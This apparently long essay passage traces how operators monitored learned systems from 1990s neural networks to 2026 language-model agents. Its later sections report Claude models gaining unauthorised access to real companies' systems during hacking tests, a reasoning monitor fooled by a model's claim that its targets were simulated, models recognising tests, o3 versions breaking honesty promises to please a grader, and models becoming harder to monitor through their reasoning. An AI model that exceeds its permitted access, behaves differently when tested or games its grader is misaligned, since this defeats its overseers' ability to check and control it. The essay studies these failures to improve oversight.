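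For some dangerous tests, the outer limit is a ban on all connections to the outside world. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which nobody noticed that this limit was missing, and Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The tests were supposed to take place in a closed simulation, and the models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open.

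Anthropic had deliberately run the models without the cybersecurity safeguards in its public products, as is normal in such tests, so safety depended heavily on the environment being closed. The instructions also did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack. TechSpot reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner caused the open connection, and that Anthropic called the incidents a "failure of operational security".

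Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and no automatic limit ended it when the model reached the internet. By contrast, the F-15's flight computers checked the network's commands 80 times a second. Anthropic found the first three incidents by reviewing 141,006 past test runs. That review missed a group of records, and the fourth incident, from January, was discovered only in August. A much wider search then found no others as serious.

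The models' own judgement was a poor substitute for the missing boundary. One model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran the test from various points in the original run. Another recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the exercise included it.

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, caught this behaviour reliably. A different monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the most serious case because it accepted the model's reasoning that the systems under attack were simulated. The F-15's limiter could not fail in this way, because it received only a number, with no explanation. Likewise, a monitor that counts outside connections would have raised an alarm at the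 first one, whatever the model had written about it.

Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. It also argues that Claude should behave well when other safeguards fail. Both aims are reasonable, but shortly before a test, isolation is far easier to check than the model's character.

NASA's procedures suggest how to check such a limit. The F-15's limiter read its settings from a file, and before engaging the network, the flight computers verified the file's checksum, a short code calculated from its contents. If the checksum didn't match, they locked out the experimental mode. This guards against a damaged or outdated file, but it would not have helped Anthropic if the two companies had misunderstood each other about the intended settings. Trying the connection would have helped even then. A small program inside the test environment can try to reach an outside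 address, and the test should start only if the attempt fails. In a 34-hour run, the program should keep trying, because somebody may change the settings partway through.

Testers can't block internet access completely when the task requires it. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions there. In such tests, testers can restrict the agent to a list of approved addresses. The list is harder to get right than a complete block, because an approved site may let visitors post messages or run programs that reach other systems. Testers would have to try those routes too, much as NASA's engineers inserted a fault at every half second of a manoeuvre.

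## What the record of failures shows and leaves out

NASA's engineers published the simulations in which the F-15's first monitor failed. Accounts like theirs are rare for the commercial networks of the 1990s. Those networks must have failed too, but few of their operators described the failures publicly, so the published record probably makes the networks look more reliable than they were.

### Why so few failures became public

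Banks had a legitimate reason to say little, because a detailed public account of a fraud detection method would help criminals evade it. In their 2002 review of statistical fraud detection, Bolton and Hand describe the exchange of ideas in the field as "severely limited" for this reason. But secrecy also protects a bank whose network works badly, and outsiders can't tell from a bank's silence whether its network works well.

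Vendors announced sales but had no reason to announce cancellations. Chemical Online reported Chevron's order for Pavilion's emissions software, but if the plant had later gone back to a gas analyser, neither company would have gained anything by telling the trade press. A firm that tried a network for six months and gave it up had even less reason to publish.

Reporting successes more often than failures can badly distort the record. Suppose 100 companies try a neural network and 40 succeed. If half of the successful companies publish an account, but only one in 15 of the others does, readers will find 20 successes and 4 failures. The success rate will appear to be 83% instead of 40%.

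In *How Effective Are Neural Networks at Forecasting and Prediction?*, Adya and Collopy (1998) examined 48 studies of business forecasting from 1988 to 1994. They based their conclusions on 22 of them, 18 of which favoured neural networks. Eleven of the 22 had flaws in how the researchers had built the network, but Adya and Collopy included them because the network had been tested well and had performed well anyway. Those 11 studies are good evidence that networks can work, but they make 18 out of 22 less fair as a success rate, because they would have been excluded if their networks had performed badly. Of the 11 studies in which the network was both well built and well tested, only seven favoured networks.

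Many networks only gave advice, which also hid their errors. If PAPNET failed to display the abnormal cells and the cytologist passed the slide, the laboratory's records would show an ordinary missed smear. People with access to the data and no stake in the product uncovered many of the failures that did become public. For example, researchers found that mammography software didn't help radiologists, and assessors found that Questar classified unfamiliar data as wakefulness.

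### A bomb detector that met its specification

One of the better-documented withdrawals involved a machine for finding bombs in airline luggage. Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) built it for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which asked for faster delivery after a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in December 1988. The machine bombarded each bag with neutrons and measured the resulting gamma rays, in which the nitrogen in explosives produces a recognisable pattern.

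SAIC first classified the readings with a linear statistical method. According to COMAP's teaching module *Neural Networks*, this meant grouping the luggage by size and setting the machine for each group, so SAIC switched to a neural network as its deadline approached. *Detection of explosives in checked airline baggage using an artificial neural system* (Shea and Lin, 1989) compared the two methods on field-test data from a prototype and found the network better over a substantial range. In 1990, SAIC told Congress that the system had been 95% accurate at several California airports, with false alarms on 5% of bags (Bozorgmanesh, *Thermal Neutron Activation (TNA) Explosive Detection System (EDS)*).

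At 10 bags a minute and that false-alarm rate, staff would have to search 30 harmless bags an hour at every machine. If one bag in ten million contained a bomb, they would search about 500,000 harmless bags for each bomb.

Critics had predicted the problem. On the day the first detector began operating at Kennedy Airport in 1989, the Los Angeles Times article *FAA's New Bomb Detector Flawed, Researchers Say* reported warnings that it would raise too many false alarms and probably miss a bomb as small as the one at Lockerbie. The airlines' trade association objected that nobody had tested it for long in normal operation, according to the same newspaper's *Bomb Detection Firm Sees a Sales Boom*. In May 1990 a presidential commission opposed using the machines. It found that they couldn't detect the likely amount of explosive without an unacceptable number of false alarms (Flight Safety Foundation,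 1994).

By November 1991 the FAA had taken four of its six bomb-detection machines out of regular use and dropped a plan to buy up to 150 more at $1.1 million each. *Science Corp.'s 'Magic Bullet' for Bomb Detection Misfires With FAA* (1991) reports that the agency conceded the machines met their specification. The specification was too narrow because the FAA had misjudged which explosives, and in what amounts, could bring down an aircraft. The agency also complained about false alarms and the size of the machines, which weighed 10 tons.

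The neural network was probably not the main cause of the false alarms. Wool and leather contain nitrogen, as explosives do, so a threshold low enough to catch a small bomb will flag more ordinary suitcases, whichever program sorts the readings. Shea and Lin had shown that the network beat the older method, which is much easier than being good enough for an airport.

The case also shows how failures drop out of the record. The newspaper's account of the withdrawal doesn't mention a neural network. COMAP credits the network with faster sorting and on-time delivery, so anyone collecting examples from teaching materials would count the case as a success.

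### Plant sensors pushed out of range

The Chemical Processing article *Consider Robust Inferential Sensors* (2014), by three engineers at Dow Chemical and a recently retired colleague, gives a franker account of industrial networks. Plants had used networks since the early 1990s to estimate quantities such as polymer quality from temperatures, pressures and flows. The engineers complain that these networks did poorly outside the range of their training data, needed frequent retraining by specialists, and required special software licences. Production staff also disliked programs they couldn't interpret, and the article gives this as one reason networks never spread on a mass scale.

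The engineers estimate that at least 30% of all such software sensors, whatever method they use, end up working 20% outside the range of the data used to build them. This can happen when demand for a product changes, for example, or when the plant replaces equipment. The article doesn't explain where the figure comes from, but if it is roughly right, novel inputs were a common problem in these plants.

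The paper also promotes a rival method, Dow's automated search for short equations. It reports that these equations can stay reliable 20–25% outside the original range, but later says that going 20% outside requires an entirely new model. The equations passed their emissions audits for ten years, including after Dow rebuilt the turbines in 2008. This is good evidence for the equations, but Dow didn't run a neural network alongside them for comparison.

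The vendor's emissions system that Dow replaced may not have been a neural network, since *Successful Industrial Application of Robust Inferential Sensors for NOx Emissions Monitoring* doesn't identify the system's method.

### The network that learned the weather

The most famous story about an early neural network failing is probably untrue. In the usual version, the US Army trained a network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network sorted a held-out set perfectly but did no better than chance on new photographs. The photographer had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the empty forest pictures on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

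The story is sound as a lesson about testing. By the 3/n rule, 100 held-out photographs classified without an error would put the error rate below 3%. But if the photographer took all the pictures on two days, the test contained only two independent examples of weather, and the held-out pictures had the same flaw as the training data.

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, by Gwern Branwen, collects versions of the story about a neural network trained to detect tanks. The versions go back to 1992, and Branwen found no original source for any of them. One person recalled hearing a version about pigeons in 1984. The experiment is variously said to have taken place in the 1960s, in the 1980s or during the 1991 Gulf War, with tanks that were American, Soviet or made of plywood. Depending on the version, the network had actually learned to detect clouds, shadows, the time of day or a difference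 in how the film was developed. The versions also differ on whether the photos with tanks were the sunny ones.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, did much to spread the story. He called it a "legend" in a 1992 article with Stuart Dreyfus, but in his book of the same year he told it in nearly the same words without saying it was a legend.

Branwen traces the story to a question from the audience at a talk. In 2013, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote that he had attended a talk in Los Angeles about 50 years earlier, where the speaker described a network that could detect tanks. Fredkin had stood up and suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones, but he didn't mention anyone checking whether this was true.

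The talk may have been about a project at the electronics company Philco-Ford, where Kanal and Randall developed a way to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Their image processing removed overall brightness, so their program probably could not have relied on it in the way Fredkin suggested. Kanal later recalled that the program worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The classification prevented the researchers from publishing results that might have stopped the rumour.

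Branwen's case against the familiar story is strong, because he and others searched for years and found only authors citing one another. His account of its origin is plausible but less certain. Fredkin was recalling a remark from fifty years earlier, and nobody has established which project he heard about.

The story probably became the standard warning partly because teachers had so few real failures to use. People can follow it without mathematics, it has a good punchline, and it doesn't embarrass any particular company. Even people who doubted it passed it on, including the programmer Neil Fraser, who wrote in 1998 that it "might be apocryphal, but it doesn't really matter".

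It matters whether a case is real, because real cases contain details that an invented one can't supply. Thomas Dietterich's team photographed 54 classes of insects in vials of alcohol, one class at a time. Different bubbles formed on different days, and the classifier learned to identify the classes by their bubbles. The team discovered this from a map of which parts of each image had influenced the answer. The remedy is to photograph the specimens in random order, which a researcher can do without knowing in advance what might go wrong.

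New legends can form quickly. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, to test a tool for explaining its answers. By 2017 a writer had presented this as an accident.

Branwen thinks that the tank story exaggerates the danger of biased training data. Modern image networks are less likely to rely on brightness alone, partly because developers train them on altered copies of each picture, including lighter and darker ones. He also cites Torralba and Efros, who in 2011 took a program trained to recognise cars in one collection of photographs and tested it on another. The program still worked to some extent, but its accuracy fell sharply, from 57% to 36%.

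He is less convincing when he argues that if biased data often made deployed systems useless, people could cite plenty of real examples. Companies had good reasons to keep such examples private, and researchers who could examine the data have since found more of them. In 2018 Zech and colleagues showed that networks could tell which hospital had taken a chest X-ray, and that networks trained to detect pneumonia often did worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

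### Google Flu Trends

Outsiders could study Google Flu Trends much more closely than a bank's fraud detector, because Google published its estimates and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the figures it was built to predict. Google Flu Trends was a learned statistical model, not a neural network. It used the frequency of certain Google searches to estimate the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, and its estimates were available about two weeks before the CDC's figures.

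In early 2013 the estimates were more than double the CDC's figures. Lazer, a political scientist, says they were 130% too high at the winter's peak. He and three colleagues reported in *Science* in March 2014 that the model's estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011.

Lazer and his colleagues proposed two main causes. One was that Google had built the model by searching 50 million search terms for the best match to only 1,152 data points. With about 43,000 candidate terms per data point, many will match by chance or because they follow the seasons. The developers had to remove searches about high-school basketball, which is popular in the same months as flu. Lazer and his colleagues called the first version "part flu detector, part winter detector". It missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came outside the normal flu season.

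The other cause was changes to the search engine. In June 2011 Google began to suggest additional search terms, and by February 2012 it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could have increased flu-related searches without any increase in flu. This is concept drift, caused here by the company that ran the model. The evidence is circumstantial, though, because Google never published the model's 45 search terms. The researchers had to use another Google tool, and found that searches for flu treatments and for how to tell flu from a cold rose and fell with the model's errors.

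Google's engineers had blamed the overestimates on heavy news coverage of flu, which frightened healthy people into searching. Lazer's team accepted that this may have contributed in the winter of 2012–13, but pointed out that it couldn't explain why the estimates had been too high for more than two years.

A simple benchmark would have exposed the problem. The researchers projected the CDC's older figures forward, adjusted for the time of year, and compared the average errors:

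| Method | Average error, in percentage points of doctor visits |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.486 |
| Older CDC figures alone | 0.311 |
| Both combined, with regular correction | 0.232 |

Even CDC figures that were three weeks old did better than Google's model. Goel and colleagues reported in 2010, before the long run of overestimates began, that the model was hardly more accurate than a simple projection. Google also had better labels than any bank, because they arrived within about two weeks and covered every estimate. A running check like CUSUM could therefore have revealed the bias within a few months.

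The last row of the table supports a more generous view of the model. The searches contained useful information, and Google could have corrected most of the error by regularly comparing the model's estimates with the CDC's figures.

Broniatowski, Paul and Dredze, who tracked flu through posts on Twitter, wrote to *Science* in response. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues agreed in their reply, titled *Twitter* (2014), that such data had great potential and that other projects did not necessarily share the faults of Google Flu Trends. They were less impressed by Google's autumn 2013 repairs to the model, and titled their evaluation of the next season "Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick". Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

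### The same advice, twenty years later

In the year Google gave up on flu estimates, its engineers published an influential paper on the cost of keeping learned systems running. Sculley, Holt and colleagues, in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, borrow the term "technical debt" from software engineering, where it means the future work that a quick solution creates. Much of their advice would have been familiar to the operators of earlier networks:

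| Advice from Google in 2015 | Earlier practice |
|---|---|
| Compare average predictions with what really happened | EPA's accuracy tests |
| Limit the system's actions and alert a person when it reaches a limit | The limits on the F-15's network |
| Monitor the systems that supply the inputs | Pavilion's second network, which checked the sensors |
| Test input data as carefully as code | Paven's rule that data are part of the program |
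| Make it possible to repeat results | Paven's recorded random seeds |

Sculley and colleagues warn that a model could pass the first check by always predicting the average. They recommend making the comparison separately for different groups of cases. EPA had addressed the same weakness six years earlier with its correlation test.

Other parts of the paper were new, or at least much more developed. Google had many models that used one another's outputs, sometimes without the engineers in charge knowing. If a team corrects a faulty signal, a model that has learned to compensate for the fault may get worse. In another example, a company introduces new product numbers but leaves the old ones in the data. A year later, somebody deletes the code that supplies the old numbers, and a model that still relies on them fails. An emissions network with a dozen sensors at one plant had far fewer such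 dependencies.

Sculley and colleagues seem to have rediscovered most of the older advice. None of their 17 references is to an operator of a learned system in the 1990s, and they credit "accumulated folk wisdom". The missing citations don't prove this, because a short paper can't cite everything and engineers also learn from one another at work. They do cite a 2013 paper on online advertising by Bottou, who had helped build the cheque reader, so at least one person had experience of both periods.

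Google's engineers also had little earlier work to draw on. Lloyd's Register kept its guidelines confidential, the banks kept their results private, and few web engineers had reason to read the part of the federal code that contained EPA's rules.

### Incident reports in 2025 and 2026

AI companies now publish details of their failures that a 1990s bank would almost certainly have kept to itself. Anthropic's account of Claude's three faults in 2025 gives dates, the share of requests affected and the reasons its tests missed the problem. OpenAI admitted that it had overruled its expert testers before releasing the flattering version of GPT-4o. In both cases users had already noticed that something was wrong, so the companies would have found it difficult to stay silent. Anthropic's 2026 report on its models' break-ins is stronger evidence of openness, because the company found the first three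 break-ins by searching its own records.

These reports are voluntary, and the company decides what to count. They rarely include the number of people who acted on a bad answer, which would show how much harm a fault did. The companies that build products on these models publish much less. A retailer can drop an AI customer-service agent after a bad month without leaving a public record, just as a factory could when it gave up on a neural network in 1994.

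Since 1984, US manufacturers of medical devices have had to tell the FDA when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. This requirement works well when a pacemaker stops, but less well for a screening aid, because years may pass before anyone connects a cancer with an abnormal smear that was missed.

Governments have introduced similar duties for the most capable AI models. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of these models to report serious incidents to regulators. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

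California defines such incidents narrowly. They include deaths or injuries from a loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Neither the GPT-4o update nor Claude's three faults would clearly have qualified, so the public would still have depended on the companies' willingness to explain them. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. From 2027 the state must publish an anonymized yearly summary. This should show how many incidents developers reported, but it may not give other operators enough information to avoid the same mistakes.

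## Assumptions that fail for language models and agents

Most of the early operators' practices depend on at least one of four advantages, and a company that runs an agent on a rented language model may have none of them. A bank with a fraud network in the 1990s could count the network's mistakes, because each was either a fraud it missed or an honest customer it flagged. An analyst could check a flagged payment by phoning the customer. The network could not distinguish a test from ordinary work, and its weights stayed the same until the bank replaced them.

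### Open-ended work has no single error rate

A holdout test estimates how often a network gets one kind of task wrong. People use a language model for thousands of kinds of tasks, so its error rate depends on who is using it and what they ask for. It can also depend on small details of the request.

In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google measured how much a model's answers vary with details such as names or layout, and from one try to the next. They assembled 136 simple tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. Each task has four versions that differ in these details. Eighteen models answered all 544 questions six times.

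If a model gets c of its six answers to a question right, the chance that four tries picked at random from the six are all right is:

P(four right) = (c/6) × ((c − 1)/5) × ((c − 2)/4) × ((c − 3)/3)

The score for a task is the product of this figure across its four versions. A model that makes one mistake in 24 answers has c = 5 for one version, which gives 1/3 for that version and therefore only 33% for the whole task.

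| Model | Right on a single try | Right on every try and version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try and averaged 86% on the stricter measure, which requires all 16 answers to a question to be right. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes had been spread evenly and at random across questions, it would have got all 16 right on only about 70% of them. It did much better because most of its mistakes were on a few questions that it almost always got wrong. An operator can find such faults by testing. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and the rest from questions that it sometimes got right.

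The researchers kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong, so the 86% doesn't estimate everyday reliability. It also doesn't show that people would do better. People working without tools got 90.8% of the original versions right on a single try, which is lower than the best models' scores, and nobody asked them to answer repeatedly.

The results show why one figure can't describe a general model. On the stricter measure, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks but 69.9% on visual tasks. The model would average about 95% in an office whose work was 90% calculation and 10% pictures, but about 73% in an office with the opposite mix.

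An operator can make the error rate meaningful again by narrowing the task, but limiting it to one subject is not enough. When 18 models were given four versions of a spatial question, 15 of them failed the same version. The models got 78 of 108 answers to that version wrong, compared with 11 of 324 for the other three combined. A company that uses a model to read delivery notes should therefore test each note several times and in several layouts.

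Staff also can't predict which cases a model will get wrong from how hard the cases seem to them. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models were weakest at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found among the easiest tasks. A manager who has people review only the cases that seem difficult could be picking the wrong ones.

A company tests a model together with its settings. When Kelly and colleagues lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning setting from high to low, its score on mathematical and symbolic tasks fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, while its score on visual tasks hardly changed. A customer who lowers this setting to save money has to repeat the test, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

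### Models that can recognise a test

Operators of fraud-detection networks in the 1990s were used to thieves changing their behaviour to avoid detection. But the networks themselves received the same kinds of numbers in tests as in use, and nothing in their training would have led them to treat the two differently. When ordinary software behaved well only during tests, someone had programmed it to, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars.

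Some current language models can often tell a test from real use without anyone programming them to. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether somebody was likely to use the output or to score it. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scored higher than a randomly chosen real one ranged from 76% to 89% across the models, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

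Part of such a result can come from writing style. In a separate experiment, every model rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use, and which model wrote a transcript explained 11% of the variation in scores. The insect classifier that relied on bubbles had the same kind of fault. Li and colleagues recommend using real transcripts from the same family as the model under test, and they apply a partial correction where those aren't available.

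They measured only whether a model can recognise a test when asked. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, found that whether a model recognises a test can be a poor guide to whether it behaves differently in it. Recognition alone therefore does not prove that a test result is wrong, but it can make the result hard to use. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable.

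A related problem starts in training, when developers use a grader, usually a program that scores each answer. A model may learn to pursue whatever the grader rewards instead of what the developers wanted. As long as the two agree, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which one it is pursuing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two goals by changing what a model believed.

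They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each on invented documents according to which the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. Another copy learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a programming task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest:

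| | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each percentage comes from about 300 runs, so chance is unlikely to explain either difference. The late version could keep its promise, since it did so 91% of the time when it believed honesty would be rewarded. But these were unfinished versions of o3, not the one OpenAI released, and the strength of the trend varied across the researchers' other tests. The experiment is good evidence that training can produce this behaviour, but much weaker evidence of how common it is in products.

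Højmark and colleagues trained the beliefs into the model because a model that reads about a grader's preference in its instructions may take this for a test. In an example they show, GPT-5.5 took it for a test and chose the code style that users preferred over the grader's. A simple test for grader-seeking could therefore give a reassuring result only because the model recognized it as a test.

Recognition weakens the 3/n rule in particular. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises a fraction r of the n test cases. Only the other cases say anything about real use, so after a clean run the limit on the failure rate becomes:

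p ≈ 3 / (n × (1 − r))

If the model recognises 90% of 3,000 test cases as tests, the limit rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognises all of them, no number of tests can establish a limit. This calculation is pessimistic, because a model may behave the same way whether or not it recognises a test, but an evaluator who can't rule out a difference in behaviour has little reason to quote 0.1%.

Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real conversations. In 2025, Williams and colleagues proposed removing the last answer from a conversation and having the new model write a replacement. When Li's team tried this, the conversations still carried traces of the original model, even after the new model had rewritten the last nine messages.

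Checking a random sample of an agent's finished jobs, say 1%, is more reliable because every job is real and the agent can't tell which ones will be checked. Fraud detection already depended on this kind of evidence. Even when thieves changed their methods, they couldn't stop an honest customer from finding a strange charge on a statement.

The evidence has to come from something the model can't easily influence, unlike the user ratings that misled OpenAI about its GPT-4o update. A shop that wants to know whether its customer-service agent solves problems should count the refunds that reached customers and the people who had to write again, rather than the conversations the agent marked as resolved. This works for ordinary mistakes that the shop can correct afterwards. When an action could do serious harm the first time, an audit comes too late, so the company needs to limit what the agent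 can do.

### Work that people cannot easily check

A clerk could read a rejected cheque in seconds, but an agent may work for hours and produce a report or large program that would take a person days to check. Developers have partly relied instead on the model's chain of thought, the notes it writes for itself while working towards an answer. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a typical setup in which one leading AI agent monitors another by reviewing its actions and chain of thought.

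The method works only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters. In March 2026 OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over what their reasoning showed. This was reassuring, because such models will have difficulty keeping evidence of misbehavior out of their written reasoning.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied two abilities that make it less useful to monitor a model by reading its reasoning: reasoning without writing anything down, and controlling what the written reasoning shows. Models reason better without writing when pretraining has made them better at predicting text, and some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, and training on text written by other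 models, can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor this way as they grow more intelligent.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of models before release. Many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The post *astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card for Astra, which reports that the model's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than the reasoning of earlier models did. Because OpenAI has an interest in finding its models easy to monitor, its agreement with the institute makes the trend more credible.

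*Humanity's First Exam* shows that a model can answer questions correctly while leaving very little written reasoning to read. On its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 14 tokens of reasoning per question and got 94.9% right. The questions were easy, so this result doesn't show that the model could do long or dangerous tasks without writing out its reasoning.

Customers often see even less of a model's reasoning than the developer does. *Beyond Training* (2026), which surveyed suppliers' documents in May, found that OpenAI gave customers summaries of the reasoning and a count of its tokens, but not the full text. Some of Anthropic's models left the reasoning out by default. A summary can save a reader time, but another model usually writes it, and the customer can't check what it omits.

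The loss is serious for developers who rely on written reasoning to monitor their models. But operators in the 1990s had no written reasoning to read. Pomerleau, for example, had to judge ALVINN by its steering. Operators can still judge a model by its results if they choose work whose results can be checked.

Mathematics is the clearest example of work that can be checked without knowing how the model produced it. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and there is a version of the proof for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. A mathematician still has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the right one. Software tests are a weaker check of the same kind, since they cover only the cases somebody included. An accounts department can require an agent's entries to match the bank's records to the cent.

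Most reports and plans can't be checked automatically, so a company has to pay people to examine a sample. Suppose an agent writes 2,000 market reports a month and an expert needs two hours to check one. Checking a sample of 60 takes 120 hours. If three of them contain a serious error, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 14%. That is expensive for such an imprecise estimate, which is also only as accurate as the expert's judgments. A company that can't afford this could give the agent smaller tasks, such as collecting the figures for each report. A person can compare those figures with the source in a few minutes.

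Monitors that read a model's activations don't depend on its written reasoning, but they can also miss problems, and they require access to the model's internals, which customers seldom have. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

### Renting a model that its maker can change

A plant that trained its own emissions network could store the weights and retrain when it chose, and EPA could require it to hand over the training data. Many companies now use a language model through the supplier's servers. They have neither the weights nor the training data, and the supplier decides when to change or withdraw the model.

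Google's own researchers used the newly released Gemini 3.5 Flash to help select questions for *Humanity's First Exam* in the summer of 2026. Before they began the final tests, Google had retired the model and was sending its requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so they had to leave 3.5 Flash out of the results. A customer who had validated 3.5 Flash would have been getting answers from a different model.

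Suppliers often let customers request a dated version of a model, which protects them from an announced replacement but may not protect them from unannounced changes. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) raises the question of whether a service still labelled "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" is running the same configuration as when it was evaluated. The supplier may honestly consider it the same model after changing the surrounding software.

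A hosted model can change even if its weights are public. Of the 37 likely changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected in hosted services, 34 affected models with public weights. When the researchers asked two of the hosting companies about the changes, both said they couldn't share details, and one added that it makes changes regularly. Some of the changes may have been harmless.

Outsiders can check a model for changes in several ways. One method covered in *Referential Security* uses eight questions to tell 42 versions of language models apart with over 95% accuracy, which is enough to catch a supplier that has switched to another version on that list. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes a more sensitive check for smaller changes. The software finds questions for which a model is almost equally likely to produce either of two next tokens, because even a tiny change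 in the model can shift those odds. It asks the questions again later and compares how often each token appears, at about a thirtieth of the cost of alternatives. But *Referential Security* also cites a study in which Cai and colleagues concluded that software alone does not reliably detect subtle substitutions.

Chishti and Oyinloye propose that customers treat a new model version like any other software component they depend on. An automatic gate would test each update against the customer's safety and performance standards, and block any that failed until someone had reviewed the failure. The gate would test updates much as a bank tests a challenger before replacing its champion. This works when the supplier announces a new version and keeps the old one running. If the supplier changes the model behind an existing label, the gate cannot block the change. The customer can only notice it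 afterwards and switch to another model or a person.

A company that needs a fixed model can run one with public weights on its own computers. It can compute a checksum of the weights, as NASA did for the settings of the F-15's limiter, and keep the surrounding software unchanged. It must also secure and maintain the system itself, and may have to accept a less capable model. For a narrow job such as sorting letters, that may be worthwhile. A company that needs the most capable model will often have to rent it, and should at least negotiate notice of changes and a period in which the old and new versions are both available.

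Owning a model's weights still doesn't give a company the training data, which can be important for finding faults. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from NIST, the US standards institute, describes an exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without access failed.

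The supplier knows when it changed the model, but it often doesn't know whether a customer's deliveries arrived or its patients recovered. The customer may know these outcomes without knowing when the model changed. A 1990s bank had both kinds of information in-house and could compare them, but a supplier and customer now have to agree to share theirs. Rao and colleagues report that privacy law, trade secrets and the fear of legal liability all discourage this sharing.

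### Official guidance on monitoring

The NIST report is the fullest official account of these difficulties. NIST held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. The report divides monitoring into six kinds, which cover whether the system still works as intended, whether the service is dependable, how people interact with the system, whether it is secure, whether it complies with rules, and how it affects society on a large scale.

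The report maps the problems and does not prescribe a method. Participants said there were no trusted standards for monitoring, and one found it "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Several of their questions have precise answers in EPA's rule for emissions software:

| Question from the NIST workshops | EPA's answer for emissions software |
|---|---|
| What should an operator measure? | The difference between the estimate and a reference measurement |
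| How large a deviation should lead to action? | More than 10% at high concentrations, with looser limits at low ones |
| How often should an operator check? | Every quarter, with a fuller test every year |
| What should happen after a failure? | The owner must prove the system again from the beginning |

EPA could write a rule this exact because an emissions network has one task, the gas can't behave differently during a test, and anyone with an analyser can measure it. NIST had to consider every use of AI, and its report says that how to monitor AI depends heavily on its use. A regulator could write a rule like EPA's for an agent that approves refunds, using payment records as the reference measurement. For a general assistant, the regulator would first have to decide which of the assistant's thousands of tasks to measure.

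Rao and colleagues also suggest that useful monitoring research outside AI may be overlooked because it uses different terms. EPA's rule is a good example, since an engineer searching for ways to monitor language models is unlikely to look under air pollution.
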